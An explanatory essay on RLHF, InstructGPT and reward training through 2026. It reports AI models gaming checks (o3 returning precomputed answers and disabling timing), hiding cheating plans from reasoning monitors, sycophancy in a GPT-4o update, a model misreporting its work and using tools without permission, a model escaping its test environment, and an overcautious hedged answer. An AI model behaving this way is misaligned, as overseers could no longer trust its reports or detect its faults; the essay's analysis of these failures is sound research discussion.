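Unlike most of FLAN's tasks, much of what people want from a language model, such as a story or a list of ideas, has no right answer that somebody has already written down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with such requests by training a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on people's judgements, scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

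Customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI first paid people to write prompts that did. Once an early InstructGPT model was available, most prompts came from customers trying it out.

For about 13,000 prompts, paid raters wrote the response they thought the user wanted. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which is instruction tuning with a wider range of tasks.

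Next came comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

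Here x is the prompt, a is the response the rater preferred, b is the other response, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater prefers a. If a scores 2 points more than b, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If a scores 2 points less, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores strongly toward the opposite order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, nobody has to rate how good a response is in absolute terms.

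In the last stage the model trained on demonstrations wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, with no human involved. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises, on average, is:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The response is y, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to it, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to it before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that starting point, and the constant β sets its size. A response that has become 100 times more probable receives a penalty of 4.6β. The reward model is a proxy that is reliable only for responses fairly similar to those that people have compared, so without the penalty, the model being trained could drift towards odd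 responses that the reward model scores highly but no rater would like.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

About 40 contractors did the rating. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They also did the main evaluation, using prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had excluded from training.

Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt that led it to follow instructions, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and they used the one that scored highest on the reward model. Since the test prompts were written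 for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

All this took little computing power compared with the original training of GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest model on demonstrations used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (about 0.13% as much), and training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 (about 1.6%).

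Tuning initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed most of this decline by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one benchmark, HellaSwag, but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the drift penalty instead worked less well and never fully restored the reading scores.

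OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data, and raters preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what customers ask for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, which dominate the public datasets, made up about 18%. These figures support Wentworth's reply to Maxwell about problems that people can't easily express as inputs and outputs. But the model trained only on the raters' demonstrations also beat the FLAN-tuned one, and because a demonstration is an input and an output, this result supports Maxwell's broader idea of what a pair could be.

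### InstructGPT as a test of the post

GPT-3 has about 135 times as many parameters as the small InstructGPT model and predicts text far better, yet raters liked its outputs less. By Wentworth's test, this looks like an alignment failure, because so much extra capability did not close the gap. Individual outputs support this reading. For example, when a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. A perfect predictor might well do what GPT-3 did, because in a list of writing exercises one request follows another.

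Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models. This is in slight tension with Wentworth's view that capability was obviously the main limit in the short term. It does not refute him, because customers mostly bring a model tasks that it can nearly do, so the sample would include few of the tasks that GPT-3 did very badly and that only a more capable model could do well.

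Raters' preferences are also an imperfect measure of economic value. A rater can prefer one of two contracts even if no client could safely sign either. The raters had not written the prompts and could not see what the responses were for. Two raters agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time. An 85% win rate is therefore good evidence that InstructGPT did what people asked more often, but only weak evidence of how much anyone would pay for it.

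The post had treated aligning GPT-3 as a matter of writing prompts, whereas OpenAI got these results by changing the model. Wentworth had allowed for this by predicting more effort on prompts "or the equivalent alignment problem for future systems". But his definitions fit the tuned model badly. He measured capability by how closely a model's text matches human writing, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT to depart from what people on the internet would have written next. Users can therefore no longer predict its responses by asking how human authors would have continued a prompt.

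The method is close to what Maxwell had proposed in the comments, except that OpenAI relied more on paid raters than on users, and asked which response was better, not whether it was correct. Maxwell had guessed that it would take a few months' work. The paper came out about twenty months after the post, although customers had used earlier versions before then. Most parts of the method predated the post. Ouyang and colleagues trace it to 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers had applied it to language models by 2019. Wentworth overlooked this work when he wrote that alignment did not yet have a real trajectory.

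The InstructGPT results weaken but don't refute Wentworth's objection to incentives, that choosing what to reward is no easier than specifying the task. The raters could recognise a good story without a formula for one, with the help of detailed instructions from the researchers, who also answered questions in a shared chat room. But the model learned the raters' habits along with their judgement. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told the raters to reward humility. It also answered a question about why people should eat socks after meditating as if its premise were true, much as GPT-3 had done with Lacker's nonsense questions in 2020.

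The experiment also did not test Wentworth's second prediction, about getting a model to do what no human can. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, which would have included a request for a working fusion generator.

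## How the two predictions fared, 2022 to 2026

Wentworth predicted that people would soon make money from better alignment, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, proved him right. OpenAI trained it with RLHF in much the same way as InstructGPT, and added conversations in which paid trainers wrote both sides. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters).

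In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". Developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Leike said OpenAI had made the model fit better with what people wanted from it and put it in a simple chat window. The chat window and free access also contributed to ChatGPT's success, so the episode does not measure the effect of RLHF on its own. But a base model in the same chat window would have responded to many questions with more questions instead of answers.

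Competitors followed, including Meta, for whose Llama 2 Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected more than a million human comparisons of responses. The economic pressure that Wentworth predicted had arrived, but it affected how companies trained their models much more than how people wrote prompts.

### Rewarding what looks good

It is harder to judge whether the methods became reliable. Wentworth thought RLHF would make reliability more difficult to achieve, and he explained why in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, three months before ChatGPT came out. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that RLHF makes it harder to see what goes wrong. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the program from reporting errors, so it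 fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time.

RLHF likewise rewards a model when its work looks good to a person. Wentworth accepted that this would fix some problems in the short term. But it also selects for whatever people systematically overlook, and he said this happens even with weak systems. His example was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it looked to the human observer as if it were holding the ball. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knew of no other alignment strategy that made problems less visible.

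Scott Emmons, a researcher, gives a more formal version in episode 33 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024). RLHF maximises the reward that a person estimates from what they can observe. Emmons checks whether the resulting behaviour looks better to the person than the truly best behaviour would, and whether the person overestimates its reward by more. The silent software meets both conditions.

In the best reply, a commenter objected that Wentworth had divided the possible futures into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. The commenter argued that if RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, it could still move a borderline case from failure to success. Wentworth answered that such cases are too rare to matter. He argued that where trial and error is enough, companies will fix the problems their customers notice without help from alignment researchers. He also thought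 trial and error was almost certain to fail for artificial general intelligence. The commenter thought research done in advance could improve the techniques or expose their failures earlier.

That exchange was about human survival, where one failure may be fatal. On the narrower question of usefulness, the commenter has the better case, since customers will pay for a product with fewer faults even if some remain hidden. An earlier experiment also suggests that it matters how far training moves a model from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) varied that distance. As it increased, the reward model's score kept rising, but people's preference for the model's summaries rose at first and then fell.

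### The GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, clearly demonstrated the problem in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. People tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

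OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it also measured whether users liked the responses. Wentworth's dashboard illustrates the same problem. But users complained in public, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. The flattery was crude enough for people to notice, however, and a milder version might have stayed in place.

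John Maxwell suggested in 2020 that OpenAI collect user feedback on whether outputs were correct, but a thumbs-up records whether the user was pleased.

### A more capable model that OpenAI did not release

The clearest case of alignment holding back a capable model came in September 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was not reliable enough to release.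 Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Both faults directly make a model less useful. People give an agent a long task so that they don't have to watch it, but a user who cannot trust its report has to check the work. The second fault is also close to what Wentworth meant by translation. Someone who assigns a job rarely lists the services the agent must not touch, because a human assistant would know to ask.

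OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier and described it as a significant step forward in alignment, including in staying within its authorised scope. The next version was more capable but did worse on something OpenAI had just improved. A company with reliable methods would not expect that result, which fits Wentworth's forecast that capability would be easier to increase than alignment.

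The case is limited as evidence. OpenAI withheld the model under its own standard, and another company might have sold it at a profit. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*. There were other signs, though. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

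### What the Remote Labor Index can and cannot separate

Capability also still limited value. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design, video and data work, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

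It is unclear how much of this rise came from better capability. The agents of 2025 were plainly bad at much of the work, but one of their common faults was incomplete deliverables, and an agent that handed in part of a video may have been unable to make the rest or may have stopped for no good reason. The newer models also differ from the older ones in several ways at once, including their training data, their reinforcement learning and the tools they can use, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

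Even perfect information about each failure would not divide the credit neatly. Suppose that an agent succeeds only if it is able to do a project and also does what the client wants, and that the two are independent. Let the chance of the first rise from 10% to 59% and the chance of the second from 25% to 70%. The success rate then goes from 2.5% to 41.3%, a gain of about 39 percentage points. Better capability alone would have added about 12 points and better alignment alone 4.5. The remaining 22 points appear only when both improve, so they belong to neither. (The percentages for the two parts are invented, and other pairs would fit just as well.)

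The index cannot show which limit was tighter, but it does show that the range of tasks where AI was worth paying for grew very quickly while alignment was imperfect. Wentworth did not claim that imperfect alignment would stop value from growing, and that claim would have been wrong.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Wentworth's other prediction was that alignment would become a much harder bottleneck once models began to surpass people. It assumed that models would go on imitating human writing. Training on verifiable rewards does not rely on imitation. It scores a model's output with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests, regardless of what a person would have written.

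The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method on a base model, with no human demonstrations, to make a model that it named R1-Zero. In the version described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model attempts each problem several times. It earns one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the required format. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to this quantity:

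advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Ignoring format, suppose four of sixteen attempts are correct, and a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

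R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages in a way people rarely do. The reward did not require the model to write like a person.

### New abilities or old ones

Since the method can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, it might add no abilities at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is:

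1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a hypothetical base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while a trained model always solves seven of them and never the other three. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 70%. With 128 attempts, the base model scores 99.9% and the trained model still scores 70%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one comparison on the thirty problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions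 they could already reach, but made them lose some others.

One objection is that a correct answer can be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hardest problems they examined. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

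Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original failed to solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weak. On some mathematics tests where the original had been strong, pass@128 hardly improved or even fell. Both sides may therefore be right about different tasks.

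The dispute affects how training fits Wentworth's distinction between alignment and capability. If training mostly draws out what the base model could already do, it counts as alignment, like a good prompt, and so do the gains it produced, which were some of the largest of the period. If it adds abilities, it counts as both. A user who sees only one answer gets much the same benefit either way.

### Proofs that nobody had written

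In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

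A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. The refutation came with a Lean proof, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input.

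These results resemble Wentworth's fusion generator example. People had been announcing false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis for generations, so a faithful imitator asked for a proof would probably have produced another. The 3-SAT literature would have misled an imitator, because many of its results assumed that no such algorithm existed. The systems nevertheless found results that no human had written. The obstacle Wentworth described was real for a base model, but the companies overcame it in mathematics.

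The results do not settle what verifiable rewards add, because base models had also improved and a mathematician helped with one of the proofs. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so saying that it would have found the proof with enough attempts does not help answer the question. Pass@k is informative only when k is a practical number of attempts.

The checker also made the results usable, because people can trust the proof without reading its 17 million lines. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem at the end expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which is a very small instance of Wentworth's translation problem. Mathematicians had already done most of that work by agreeing on exactly what the hypothesis says.

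### Work without a reliable check

A fusion generator is harder to specify. A test could measure its power output, but building the generator is slow and expensive, and the test would not show that the design could also be used to make a bomb. Much ordinary work has no decisive test. No program can check whether a legal strategy is sound or a company's plan is wise, so training for such work has to rely on the judgement of people or other models, and the score is again a proxy.

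Even an automatic check can be a poor proxy. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at research engineering tasks. In one task, instead of speeding up a piece of code, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing. A proof checker is much harder to fool than such a scoring program, which is one reason mathematics is a favourable case.

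OpenAI's researchers then found something very like Wentworth's silent software. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan, so the researchers lost the evidence they had been using to detect the cheating.

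Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, gave the bleakest version of this concern at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). Wentworth had quoted Christiano at length in his 2022 essay on how measurable proxies diverge from what people want. The commenter who disputed that essay pointed out that Christiano thought the effect much less important than Wentworth did. By 2026 that difference seems to have narrowed. The experiments support Christiano's claim that models game their grading, but they are much weaker evidence for a takeover, which would also require models to act against people on a large scale and succeed.
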